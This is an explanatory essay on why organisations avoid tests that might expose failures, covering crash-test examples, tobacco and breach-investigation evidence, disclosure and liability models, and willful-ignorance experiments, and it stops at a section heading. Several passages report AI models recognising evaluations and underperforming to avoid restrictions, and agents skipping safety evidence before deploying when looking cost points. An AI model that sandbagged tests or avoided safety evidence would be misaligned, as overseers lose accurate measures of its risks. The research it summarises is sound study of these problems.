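# Why organisations avoid tests that might reveal embarrassing failures, and what makes them look

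## What does it mean for an organisation to avoid a test?

Test avoidance means not running a test, or weakening it, because of what the result might show. Critics have accused drug companies, carmakers, armed forces and regulators of it, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI) developers. It is hard to study because an organisation that fears a result and one with a sound reason to skip the test can both end up with no result to examine.

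In an invented example, a company makes a small delivery van that has passed the frontal crash test required by law. An engineer suspects that a seat anchor would tear loose if another vehicle struck the van at an angle, and asks for a test, which would cost $80,000 and one van. If the anchor holds, the company has paid for reassurance, but if it tears, the company must redesign the seat and delay the launch, and will have a report on file that an injured driver's lawyer could read to a jury. The manager turns the request down, citing the budget. That may be true, but the manager may also have been thinking of the jury, and the decision alone doesn't show whether that was a reason.

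### Avoidance, concealment and falsification

The engineer is asking for an adversarial test, one designed to make a product or system fail rather than to show that it works. The frontal test has a known speed and angle, and the van's designers had both in mind from the start. In AI, adversarial testing is usually called red-teaming, after the red team, a group that an organisation assigns to attack its own system. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in collaboration with the system's developers.

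If the company ran the angled test, watched the anchor tear and locked the film away, it would be concealing a result it already had. Fitting a stronger anchor to the test van alone and reporting a pass would be falsification. Volkswagen's emissions scandal was also a case of falsification. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recounts, in a comparison with AI systems, that the diesel cars had software that detected a test and switched temporarily to a low-emission mode.

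Teichman, Talley and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance*. An organisation can prevent information from coming into existence, destroy it afterwards, or quarantine it from the people who would have to act on it. Only prevention is avoidance in the strict sense, since a result must exist before anyone can destroy or quarantine it. The distinction matters in practice because a law that makes companies publish their test results doesn't make them run the tests.

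In a large organisation, it is not obvious whose ignorance counts. Teichman and colleagues point out that an organisation can count as ignorant even though some of its members know, or as knowing even though each member knows only a part. In fraud cases, some American courts look at what the employee who made the false statement knew, some pool the knowledge of the whole staff, and some look at what senior officers knew. An organisation counts as avoiding a test if someone with the power to order it knew it was possible and declined for fear of the result.

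### How the main kinds of test work

A clinical trial tests a treatment against a comparator, either a placebo or another treatment. Researchers assign patients to one or the other at random, and in a double-blind trial neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving which. A new drug goes through three phases of trials, each with more people, before its maker applies for approval, and further trials often follow once the drug is on sale. Most trials are small. *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, an analysis of registrations from 2000 to 2020, gives a median enrolment of 62 people for 2020. If all 62 took the drug, a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand would have about a 6% chance of appearing even once. Finding rare harms takes an outcomes trial, which is large and long and counts events such as heart attacks and deaths instead of laboratory measures.

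To certify a product, a regulator, an approved laboratory or the maker itself checks an example against a written standard, under conditions set by that standard. If it passes, the maker may sell every copy of that design. Makers do much of this testing themselves. Carmakers, for example, run fuel-economy tests on their own new models, as Tamar Oostrom (2024) notes in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*.

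An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model a set of tasks and score its answers, for instance to learn whether it can find security holes in software or whether it will help with a dangerous request. The score depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to draw out the model's full ability. A model may fail a task at first but succeed with better instructions, extra tools or more tries, so weak elicitation understates what it can do.

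### Forms of avoidance

The simplest way for an organisation to avoid a test is not to run it. For example, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) describes internal documents from Brown and Williamson and British American Tobacco that show company lawyers steering scientists away from particular lines of research.

An organisation can also run the test under easy conditions. The van company could order the angled crash at a low speed. A drug company can compare its drug with a weak one, and Oostrom, who collected trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, found that drug companies tend to do this. The result of such a trial may be accurate, but a doctor can't learn from it whether the new drug beats the best existing one.

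Organisations also avoid tests by stopping them early, putting them off until after the launch or leaving them unrecorded. Good evidence on the last of these comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others about what happens after hackers break into a company. About half of the 23 lawyers said that their standard practice was to tell the investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". The parallel with testing is loose, because these investigations follow a failure rather than look for one. But the missing report does similar harm, because without it the company's own staff may struggle to understand how the intruders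 got in and how to stop the next ones.

The same interviews show what happens when an organisation puts an inquiry under lawyers' control. In the United States, attorney–client privilege can keep a consultant's communications out of court if a lawyer hired the consultant to help give legal advice, so lawyers hire the investigators. To protect the privilege, they then limit direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff, restrict who may see the findings, and often ask the investigators not to make recommendations. One lawyer described the fear behind this with an example in which an expert recommends nine improvements in writing, the client makes three, and one of the other six would have stopped a later attack. If the van company's law firm commissioned the crash test on these terms, the test would take place, but the engineers who could fix the anchor might never see the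 film.

Finally, an organisation can forbid outsiders to test. A sales contract or software licence may bar the customer from testing the product or from publishing the results. Such contracts bind the two parties, but Teichman and colleagues observe that part of the loss from agreements that suppress information can fall on people who did not sign them. In the van's case, those people would include its passengers.

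### Honest reasons for not testing

No organisation can run every test its staff can think of. A late-stage clinical trial costs $35 million on average, according to an estimate Oostrom cites, and money spent on one trial is not available for another.

Some tests would tell the organisation very little. Economists measure this by the value of information, which is how much better off a decision-maker expects to be with a fact than without it. If the van company has already decided to replace the seat anchor, no result from a crash test of the old one would change its plans, and the value of the test is close to nil. (The value can even be negative when other people react to the knowledge, and this is where the motive for avoidance comes in.)

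A test may also fail to measure the risk in question. AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and in some experiments models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* argues that future evaluations which ignore this possibility are likely to become uninformative. A developer might reasonably drop such an evaluation, since a meaningless pass could reassure people who ought to worry, but would still need another way to assess the risk.

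Tests can themselves be dangerous. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. In two of them, the treatment did patients significant harm on the main outcome. Cancelling those trials would have spared these patients but left doctors unaware of the danger.

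### Telling avoidance from an honest decision

Research on individuals offers a useful standard. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, count a person as actively avoiding information only if the person knows it is available and would decline it even if it were free. Experimenters can check the second condition by seeing whether people will pay to avoid the information, since cost cannot explain that choice. In one study they review, participants could learn whether they carried either of two herpes viruses, and 16% gave up $10 to avoid the result for the more feared virus, compared with 5% for the other.

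Nobody can run that experiment on a carmaker, so outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence. Real tests nearly always cost something, and Golman and colleagues add that people may use the cost to justify, to themselves or others, a refusal they made for another reason.

Internal documents that state the motive are the strongest evidence about a single decision. The tobacco papers are the standard example. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* argues from them that if the companies had sincerely doubted that smoking was harmful and addictive, they would have had no reason to fear that new research would help their opponents. That doesn't quite follow, because a company that is sure of its product might still worry about a chance finding, or about how a jury would interpret an ambiguous one. The case against the tobacco companies holds up mainly because the same papers show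 that they had recognised more than 30 years earlier that nicotine was addictive. Even a frank memo proves only its writer's motive, and other people may have agreed to the decision for other reasons.

Without such a memo, the next best evidence is that the organisation refused a cheap test after a specific warning. The low price makes cost a weaker excuse, and the warning makes it harder to argue that there was nothing to learn. How much the refusal proves depends on how often such warnings are right. If the van company's engineers raise 400 concerns a year and 390 turn out to be false alarms, refusing to test one of them looks more reasonable at the time than it does after an accident, when everyone knows which concern was right.

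Results that change with the designer of the test are weaker evidence than they appear. Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs against the same comparators under different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them. It came out ahead in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. Differences in trial length, dose and type of patient did not explain the gap. Most of it came from concealment, because sponsored trials were more likely to be published when their results favoured the maker's drug. Since Oostrom compared only trials with the same comparator, the comparison cannot measure the effect of choosing a weak one.

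A change in the rules can be more revealing if behaviour changes with it. Before 2000, 17 of the 30 heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, when investigators had to declare in advance which outcome they would judge the treatment by, 2 of 25 did (8%). Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which their investigators might have presented as the main result under the old rules. Other things also changed around 2000, possibly including the supply of effective new heart drugs, so the new rule may not explain the whole drop. The comparison shows how much room a loose test leaves for a favourable answer, but because the research was publicly funded, it shows little about commercial motives.

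A smaller case in the cybersecurity interviews gives better evidence of motive. Two court rulings, the first in 2020 and involving the bank Capital One, made lawyers less confident that they could keep investigators' reports from the people suing their clients. One lawyer recalled writing reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and going without them in at least 75% afterwards. The rulings did not make reports more expensive to write or less useful to engineers, so fear of disclosure is the most likely explanation. The figures are one person's recollection, though other lawyers described the same shift, and Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is.

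### Why known scandals are a biased sample

Most of what the public knows about test avoidance comes from cases that ended in court. Lawsuits in the United States released millions of internal tobacco documents, and the European Environment Agency notes that such insight is "not available for most corporate sectors". A case generally becomes known only if the untested product hurts people, someone traces the injuries back to it, and the organisation has left a record. If the van's anchor would have held, nobody will ask why the company did not test it. Managers who refused a test for good reasons and turned out to be right also go unnoticed. Known scandals therefore show that avoidance happens and how people go about it, but they cannot show what share of decisions not to test are avoidance, or how often avoidance ends in harm.

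*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud stays hidden, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen's former clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, had to find new auditors and came under suspicion from investors and the press. Earlier studies had found these companies no more prone to misreporting than others, but about three times as many old frauds came to light among them as among comparable companies. This suggests that ordinary scrutiny was catching about a third of frauds (the best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45). The true share is probably lower, since the extra scrutiny presumably missed some frauds too.

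The figure does not apply to untested products. Most of the frauds were allegations that the companies settled out of court, and all of them involved a misleading statement or omission that an auditor or short-seller could check against the company's real position. When nobody orders a test, there is much less to check, so the share of test avoidance that gets detected may well be even smaller.

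## When does it pay an organisation not to know?

Someone deciding alone can expect to do at least as well with a free fact as without it, because they can ignore it. A gardener who hears a weather forecast, for example, can still plant as planned. Let u(a, s) be the payoff from action a when the state of the world is s, and let E be the average over possible states. Then E[max u(a, s)] ≥ max E[u(a, s)], because choosing the best action for each state does at least as well as choosing one action for all of them.

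This assumes that the payoffs do not depend on what the decision-maker knows. An organisation's payoffs often do, because other people react to its knowledge. Buyers who hear of a bad test result pay less, and a jury that hears of one may award higher damages. Game theorists have long observed that giving one player more information can lower that player's payoff. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that this compares two different games. When he placed both situations inside one larger game and improved only one player's information, that player could not end up worse off. On this reading, information harms an organisation only when other people know, or may find out, that the organisation has it.

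### What a test is worth to the firm

Suppose a product earns a firm 100 and has a 0.2 chance of containing a serious defect. If the firm sells it untested and it is defective, the firm has a 0.3 chance of having to pay 150 for the harm. The expected cost is 0.2 × 0.3 × 150 = 9, which leaves the firm with an expected 91.

Now suppose the firm runs a free test that always finds the defect. Repairing a known defect costs 60. Leaving it in would cost 0.3 × 150 = 45 without a test report, but the report can now be used as evidence, which raises the cost of harm from 150 to 240. The extra 90 is a knowledge penalty, the additional cost an organisation bears for harm because it knew of the risk beforehand. Leaving the defect in now costs 0.3 × 240 = 72, so the firm repairs it and expects 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 88, which is 3 less than it would expect without the test.

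Without the knowledge penalty, the firm would leave in any defect it found, because a repair costs 60 and the expected loss from the defect is 45. Testing would leave the firm's expected payoff at 91, so the information would be worth 0.

The knowledge penalty works as intended on a firm that has already tested, since it makes repair cheaper than neglect. But a firm that foresees this can avoid the repair by not testing. A harsher penalty wouldn't help. Once the bill for known harm reaches 200, the firm repairs every defect it finds, and raising the bill further doesn't change its payoff from testing or from staying ignorant.

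Real tests cost money. If this one costs 2, the firm gets 86 by testing and 91 by not testing. The table shows how the comparison changes when one part of the example is different.

| Change to the example | Payoff if untested | Payoff if tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 86 |
| Repair costs 30 instead of 60 | 91 | 92 |
| The chance of having to pay for untested harm is 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 85 | 86 |
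| Untested harm also costs 240 | 85.6 | 86 |
| The firm always pays, and pays 300 | 40 | 86 |

The third row lies just past a threshold. If c is the chance that the firm has to pay for harm from an untested product, selling untested brings 100 − 30c, and testing pays once c exceeds 14/30, or about 0.47. Few firms can know their own c. If product defects come to light as rarely as Dyck and colleagues estimate that frauds do, a typical firm is below the threshold. In the fourth row, a court treats an untested firm as if it had known, which is just enough to make testing more profitable here. Whether real courts do this is a legal question.

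Society would be better off if the firm tested. If a defect does 300 of harm, an untested product does 60 of harm on average. Testing it and repairing any defect costs 2 + 12 = 14 on average, which saves society 46. The firm skips the test because it would bear all of that 14, while the harm costs it only 9.

The value of a test also depends on whether the firm can keep it secret. If the firm could be sure that nobody would ever learn of the test, it could ignore the result and leave the defect in, so free information would again be worth 0. A firm that can reliably conceal results therefore has less reason to avoid producing them. If the report instead had a one in five chance of surfacing in any lawsuit, leaving a known defect in would cost 50.4 on average instead of 45, and the free test would be worth about −1. In this example, any chance of a leak is enough to make the firm prefer not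 to test.

### Why silence does not always give a seller away

Buyers can punish a bad result without going to court, so a seller would like to hide it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality*, and the economist Paul Milgrom, in the same year, made the well-known argument that hiding should fail. They reasoned that buyers will interpret silence as bad news, which forces nearly all sellers to disclose their results.

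Suppose five makers sell vans that carry different expected harm to the buyer: 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each maker knows its own figure and can prove it, and buyers know this. If all five stayed silent, buyers would assume the average of 20, so the makers at 0 and 10 would gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the maker at 20 would then publish, followed by the maker at 30. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when only the worst maker is silent and buyers can infer that its figure is 40.

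If there are also five makers who have not tested, with the same mix of vans, buyers cannot tell them from makers hiding a result. The untested makers average 20, so if the tested makers at 30 and 40 keep quiet, the silent group of seven averages about 24.3. The tested maker at 20 still publishes, because 20 is better than 24.3. The maker at 30 does not, because buyers judge it by the group's average, which is better than its own result. The unravelling stops there, and the two worst tested vans benefit from being grouped with the untested ones.

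*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) traces this second result to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988). The result means that avoiding tests affects more than the untested product, because every firm that might plausibly not have tested makes it easier for other firms to conceal bad results.

Real buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. In a laboratory experiment, people disclosed favourable private information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback (abstract in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*).

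### What a duty to disclose does to testing

The law could require sellers to publish bad results they would otherwise hide. But as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out, a seller can then avoid liability either by disclosing whatever it learns or by learning nothing.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled how a duty to disclose risks changes the incentive to test for them. Each firm makes a different product and does not know the product's expected harm. It can pay to find out, and some firms can do so more cheaply than others. In the basic version, the firm is not liable for harm and cannot repair the product, so the test result matters to the firm only because it can change the price buyers will pay.

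Let π(h) be the firm's profit when buyers expect harm of h. Under mandatory disclosure, the value of a test to the firm, before its cost, is

E[π(h)] − π(E[h]).

The first term is the average profit of a firm that tests and publishes whatever it finds. The second is the profit of a firm that does not test, whose product buyers assume to be average. The difference is positive. If the tested firm lowered its price by the amount by which harm exceeds the average, or raised it by the amount by which harm falls short, it would sell the same quantity as an untested firm and earn the same average profit. Since it can choose its price freely, it can do better.

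The test is worth more under voluntary disclosure than under a duty to disclose. In an invented example, harm is 0 or 40 with equal odds, and a straight-line demand curve gives a profit of 2,500 when buyers expect no harm, 1,600 when they expect 20, and 900 when they expect 40. Under a duty to disclose, a tested firm averages 1,700 and an untested one makes 1,600, so the test is worth 100.

If the duty is removed and half of all firms find testing cheap enough to do, firms that find no harm publish the result and firms that find harm of 40 keep quiet. Two-thirds of the silent firms are then untested and one-third are hiding a bad result, so buyers expect harm of about 26.7 from any silent firm, and a silent firm makes a profit of about 1,344. A tested firm now makes 1,922 on average, which is 578 more than an untested firm, so the test is worth 578.

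There are two reasons for the increase. A firm with a bad result can stay silent and make 1,344, whereas the duty to disclose would have left it with 900. An untested firm makes 1,344 instead of 1,600 because buyers unfairly suspect it of hiding a bad result, which encourages testing.

A disclosure duty therefore reduces testing but does not end it. In the example, firms whose test costs less than 100 would test with or without the duty, while those whose test costs between 100 and 578 would stop testing under it. Polinsky and Shavell show that with straight-line demand, a test under the duty is worth twice as much to society as to the firm, because buyers keep part of the gain. The test in the example is then worth 200 to society, so firms would skip tests costing between 100 and 200 that society would want.

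Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall, depending on the market, and say that they could find no simple condition for telling which. Mandatory disclosure lets buyers learn about the bad products that firms have found, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to find and disclose more good ones. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can discover whether a firm has tested, for instance by making its staff testify under oath. If it can't, a firm can test, hide the result and claim ignorance, and the duty to disclose becomes much less effective.

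The basic model also assumes that no firm has a hunch about its own product before testing it, which leaves out cases like the engineer with doubts about a seat anchor. Shavell's earlier model (1994) made a similar assumption about the sale of an asset, and in it mandatory disclosure gave the best possible outcome. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that this result fails when the owner knows more than the buyer before investigating. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms in their own model had hunches, refusing to test would look suspicious even under a disclosure duty, because buyers would infer that the firm expected bad news.

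The side effect would disappear if the state could order all the right tests. American rules require some tests. Bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that the rule does not require makers to test the brakes for a heavier rider or to test how long the brake cables last. A regulator that knows less about the product than its maker will leave such gaps.

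### Tests that are too easy to pass

A seller usually chooses which test to run as well as whether to publish the result. DeMarzo and colleagues study a seller who picks a test from a menu without knowing how the product will do. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller discloses the result. Any test may also end without a usable result, so a seller's silence doesn't prove that the product did badly.

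Buyers allow for hidden results when they set a price, so on average the seller gains nothing from concealment. The choice of test still matters, because the seller could secretly use a different test from the one buyers expect. Suppose buyers expect test A, but would pay a silent seller less if they knew it had used test B. The seller can secretly run B, publish a good result, and stay silent after a bad one, collecting the higher price because buyers think it used A. Buyers who understand this will stop expecting A. The only stable choice is the test that makes a silent seller's product look as bad as possible, a result that DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle.

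Other things being equal, sellers will prefer accurate tests that rarely fail to give a result, which is good for buyers. But sellers care about accuracy only near the line between results they would publish and results they would hide. Finer grades above that line don't raise a seller's profit on average, because the best products gain what the merely adequate ones lose, and the seller doesn't yet know which kind it has. Sellers will therefore choose a pass/fail test if it is cheaper or more reliable than a detailed one.

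Sellers will also set the pass mark too low. A seller wants a pass for any product that is better than buyers would assume if the seller stayed silent. For the ten van makers, that means any van with expected harm below 24.3, so the vans at 0, 10 and 20 all get the same certificate. A harder test, passed only by the vans at 0 and 10, would move the van at 20 to the silent group, whose average is closer to its actual harm. The average squared error in buyers' estimates of harm would fall from about 157 to 144. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could improve the market by raising the minimum standard, and that when testing is costly this would also reduce the number of sellers who pay for a certificate.

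The seller in this model has no particular failure to hide, so choosing an easy test is weak evidence of test avoidance. It is stronger evidence if the seller had private information beforehand. In an extension of the model, sellers with reason to think well of their product choose harder tests to set themselves apart, and those with reason to worry choose easy ones.

### Making the firm pay for all the harm

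Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product does, no matter how careful the firm was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) considered a firm that can pay to find out how dangerous its activity is. He showed that strict liability leads the firm to get the information when its value to society exceeds its cost, and then to take the right amount of care.

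The last row of the earlier table illustrates the result. When the firm always pays the full 300, it gets 86 by testing and 40 by not testing. The difference of 46 equals what testing saves society, because the firm now bears every cost that society bears. The knowledge penalty also disappears, because the firm pays the same amount whether it knew or not.

How negligence rules affect a firm's incentive to learn about risk is less clear. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's finding that the effect depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts judge only the care a firm took or also its decision whether to learn about the risk. The paper also cites an argument by Kaplow and Shavell that negligence can make firms seek too much information, because a firm that meets the standard of care escapes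 liability altogether.

Under strict liability, it makes no difference in Polinsky and Shavell's model whether the law requires disclosure, because buyers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk. The firm still gains from a test, because it learns what its liability will cost and can set its price accordingly. But it may not run exactly the right number of tests, because a firm that sets its own price considers its profit rather than the whole benefit to buyers. Under negligence, the firm takes the required care and never pays damages, so a duty to disclose discourages testing just as it does when there is no liability.

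Shavell's result holds only if the firm always pays in full, but in practice a firm may escape detection or run out of money. In the worked example, even if the firm is certain to be held to account, it will not test if the most it can lose is below 70. Its expected cost from leaving the product untested is then less than 0.2 × 70 = 14, while the expected cost of the test and any repair is 14.

Insurance can weaken the incentive too. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model a potential injurer who dislikes risk and can buy cover at a fair price. An injurer who does not know whether an activity is safe or dangerous pays a rate based on the average risk, while one who finds out before insuring pays the rate for the actual risk. Finding out is therefore a gamble, but it also helps the injurer choose the right precautions. They show that the gamble can outweigh this benefit, so that even free information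 has a negative value. In earlier work, they found that this could not happen if insurers were unable to tell who was informed, which fits Neyman's point about other people's knowledge. The effect is probably smaller for a large company, which can absorb risks more easily than an individual can.

The same liability rule can push a firm to test too much or too little. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee (2026) looks at harm that nobody can discover until some consumers have suffered it. If the seller must compensate these early victims, it has a reason to test too much in secret, because it can then withdraw or try to fix a harmful product before the public detects the problem. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. Lee finds two ways to restore the right incentive. Courts could impose punitive damages tailored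 to the events, or the law could grant immunity for the unknowable harm, which would avoid the complicated calculations that tailored damages require.

A regulator can also make the penalty depend on how much the firm did to find out. In Poggi and Strulovici's *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020), a firm pays to gather evidence about a product bit by bit. It stops when the evidence of safety is strong enough to launch the product or the evidence of danger is strong enough to give up. The regulator can penalise the firm only if the product does damage, and a cap keeps the penalty below the full cost of that damage.

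Poggi and Strulovici prove that the firm would still launch on too little evidence even if the regulator charged the maximum penalty every time. Their proof assumes that the ratio of the harm to society's benefit from the product is higher than the ratio of the maximum penalty to the firm's profit. This can be true even when society gains more from the launch than the firm does.

The regulator does better by reducing the penalty for harm if the firm gathered strong evidence of safety before launching, and keeping it at the maximum if the firm launched on weak evidence. The discount gives the firm a reason to keep testing after it would otherwise have stopped. Unlike a knowledge penalty that falls only on firms that looked, it leaves a firm that looked hard and found good evidence of safety better off than one that did not look. The regulator needs to see how strong the evidence was at launch,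 but not what the firm privately suspected at the start.

Rewarding firms for diligence requires reliable records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers in safety-critical fields have an incentive to avoid recording dangers when no rule requires documentation and outside scrutiny of it. A discount for evidence would give firms a reason to document reassuring results, but they might still leave out the worrying ones. A regulator that saw only the selected results would be rewarding the appearance of diligence.

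### Fines and competitors

For a firm developing a new product, the main drawback of a test may be that it takes up the time of people who could be finishing the product. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them, and disbanded the team.

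In the model, a firm divides a fixed stock of resources between developing a product and investigating its harm. The more it devotes to investigation, the more likely it is to discover the harm and the less likely it is to complete the product. Anything it discovers becomes public. After the launch, a regulator that cares more about consumers than about profits can fine the firm or ban the product if there is proof of harm. Without proof, the regulator can investigate for itself and may be able to impose a precautionary ban, but it cannot impose a fine.

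Figueroa and colleagues find that any rules that lead the regulator to make the best decisions for society also lead the firm to investigate nothing. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator lets an uninvestigated product stay on the market, so the firm can only lose by producing proof that would bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans an uninvestigated product. Evidence could prevent the ban, but the firm would gain nothing by avoiding it, because the fines needed to make the regulator investigate properly take the firm's whole profit.

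The firm will investigate only if a ban is likely without evidence and the fines leave it some profit. To create these conditions, the regulator has to make worse decisions, and that may not be worth it. In one set of simulations, the product is worth 2 to society, of which 1 goes to consumers. When expected harm is 1.49, the firm should spend 40% of its resources on investigation, but under the best available rules it spends nothing. When expected harm is 1.65, it spends 38% under the best rules, compared with an ideal of 43%. If expected harm is no greater than the benefit to consumers, no combination of the fines, bans and investigation budgets in the model will make the firm investigate.

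These results apply to products that are hard to change once someone has identified the harm, such as asbestos or tobacco. A carmaker that could replace a weak seat anchor would have a further reason to test. In the model, every discovery becomes public. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that if firms could hide their findings, regulators would be more cautious, which could weaken or strengthen the firms' reasons to investigate.

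Competition reduces how much each firm investigates. Figueroa and colleagues add a second firm to their model and let the winner take the whole market. In their numerical example, a firm with no competitor puts 47.5% of its resources into investigation. With two firms and only a little luck in who wins, each puts in nothing, because diverting any resources would probably lose it the market. When luck matters more, each puts in 18%, and when it matters more still, 31%. In the last case, the chance that at least one firm discovers the harm is 52%, higher than with a single firm. Competition can therefore make discovery more likely even though each firm investigates less, but only when the winner is hard to predict.

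## Why do people inside an organisation choose not to look?

The models in the last section treat a firm as a single decision-maker concerned with profit. In practice, individuals decide whether to order a test, and they may have reasons of their own. Some of those reasons have little to do with lawsuits or sales, and they appear even in laboratory experiments where strangers play for a few dollars.

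### The moral wiggle room experiment

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a version of the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides what two people will be paid. The dictator could take $6 and leave an anonymous receiver $1 (option A), or take $5 and leave the receiver $5 (option B). According to Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013), 74% of dictators gave up the extra dollar and chose B.

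Other dictators played a version that hid the receiver's payoffs. They knew they would still get $6 for choosing A and $5 for choosing B, but there was a 50% chance that the receiver's payoffs for A and B had been swapped.

| | Dictator gets | Receiver gets, if interests conflict | Receiver gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The dictator could find out which column applied by clicking a button, at no charge. Anyone who wanted the receiver to do well had a good reason to click. If the dictator didn't click, the receiver would get $3 on average under either option. A dictator who clicked could make sure the receiver got $5, and would have to give up a dollar only half the time.

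Even so, 44% of the dictators did not click, and 86% of those chose A. Of those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the receiver's, only 25% took the extra dollar.

If 74% of people cared about the receiver's payment for its own sake, about that many should have clicked. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people in the first version chose fairly mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann suggests, more charitably, that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. Either motive would lead to the same behaviour in a firm. A manager who would replace a seat anchor they knew was weak may feel no duty to check it.

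The result has held up well. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. About 40% of participants avoided easily available information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, two members of the team put the share of altruistic choices across 22 studies at 55% with full information and 39% without it.

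### Protecting a self-image or not paying attention?

Vu and colleagues found that people who had asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to choose the altruistic option than people who had received it without asking. Some participants may not have bothered to click, but if carelessness alone explained who clicked, the two groups should have been equally generous. The team inferred that people who wanted to help tended to look, and that some of the others stayed ignorant to avoid thinking badly of themselves.

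That inference has a gap, because people who will take the larger payment regardless have no use for the information and may have no self-image to protect. If they skip the button, those who click it will look generous by comparison. As tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, A is the obvious choice for anyone who has not looked, whatever their reason. A number of generous people skipping the button out of carelessness would therefore be enough to explain the fall in altruistic choices too.

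One study of 878 people recruited online tested competing explanations for why people choose not to look. Each participant made three kinds of choice, once with every payment visible and once with one payment hidden behind a button. An excuse for selfishness was useful only when the participant's own money was at stake.

| What the participant decided | Plausible reasons for not looking | Did not look | Shift in choices when a payment was hidden |
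|---|---|---|---|
| How to divide money between themselves and a charity | An excuse, dislike of trade-offs, inattention | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Whether to divide money between two charities fairly or efficiently | Dislike of trade-offs, inattention | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| How much a charity should get, when one option was plainly better | Inattention | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

Taking the participant's own money out of the decision barely changed how many people looked. Tho Pesch and colleagues then followed individuals across the three settings. Of the decisions not to look when the participant's own money was at stake, 41% came from people who looked in the other two settings. About half of those people had also given to the charity when they could see its payment and kept the money when they could not. So only 21% of the decisions not to look are consistent with seeking an excuse, while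 33% are consistent with inattention and 19% with a dislike of trade-offs. The 21% may be too low, because some of the people who kept the money whether or not they could see the charity's payment may have stayed ignorant to avoid feeling bad about it.

Inattention can't be the whole explanation either. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, review an experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to make an active choice, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. This looks like inertia, but people readily overcame the default of staying ignorant when ignorance would not have given them an excuse. In some other studies, people stayed ignorant even though it cost them money, which meets the standard for active avoidance that Golman and colleagues proposed.

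Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave four AI models acting as agents a similar choice. In 900 invented scenarios, a model could inspect safety evidence or deploy a system at once. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. When the scenario offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. In a smaller follow-up, all four models always looked when looking carried no penalty and created no duties, but a penalty of 60 points cut the rates to between 18% and 72%. A duty to fix any problem found had little effect on its own, although o3 often declined to look when the duty came with a threat of cancellation. The models therefore seem to have skipped evidence mostly because inspecting it lost them points. The prompts told them that the evidence might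 exist and how many points they would lose by inspecting it, which an agent at work might have to work out for itself.

### From the laboratory to the firm

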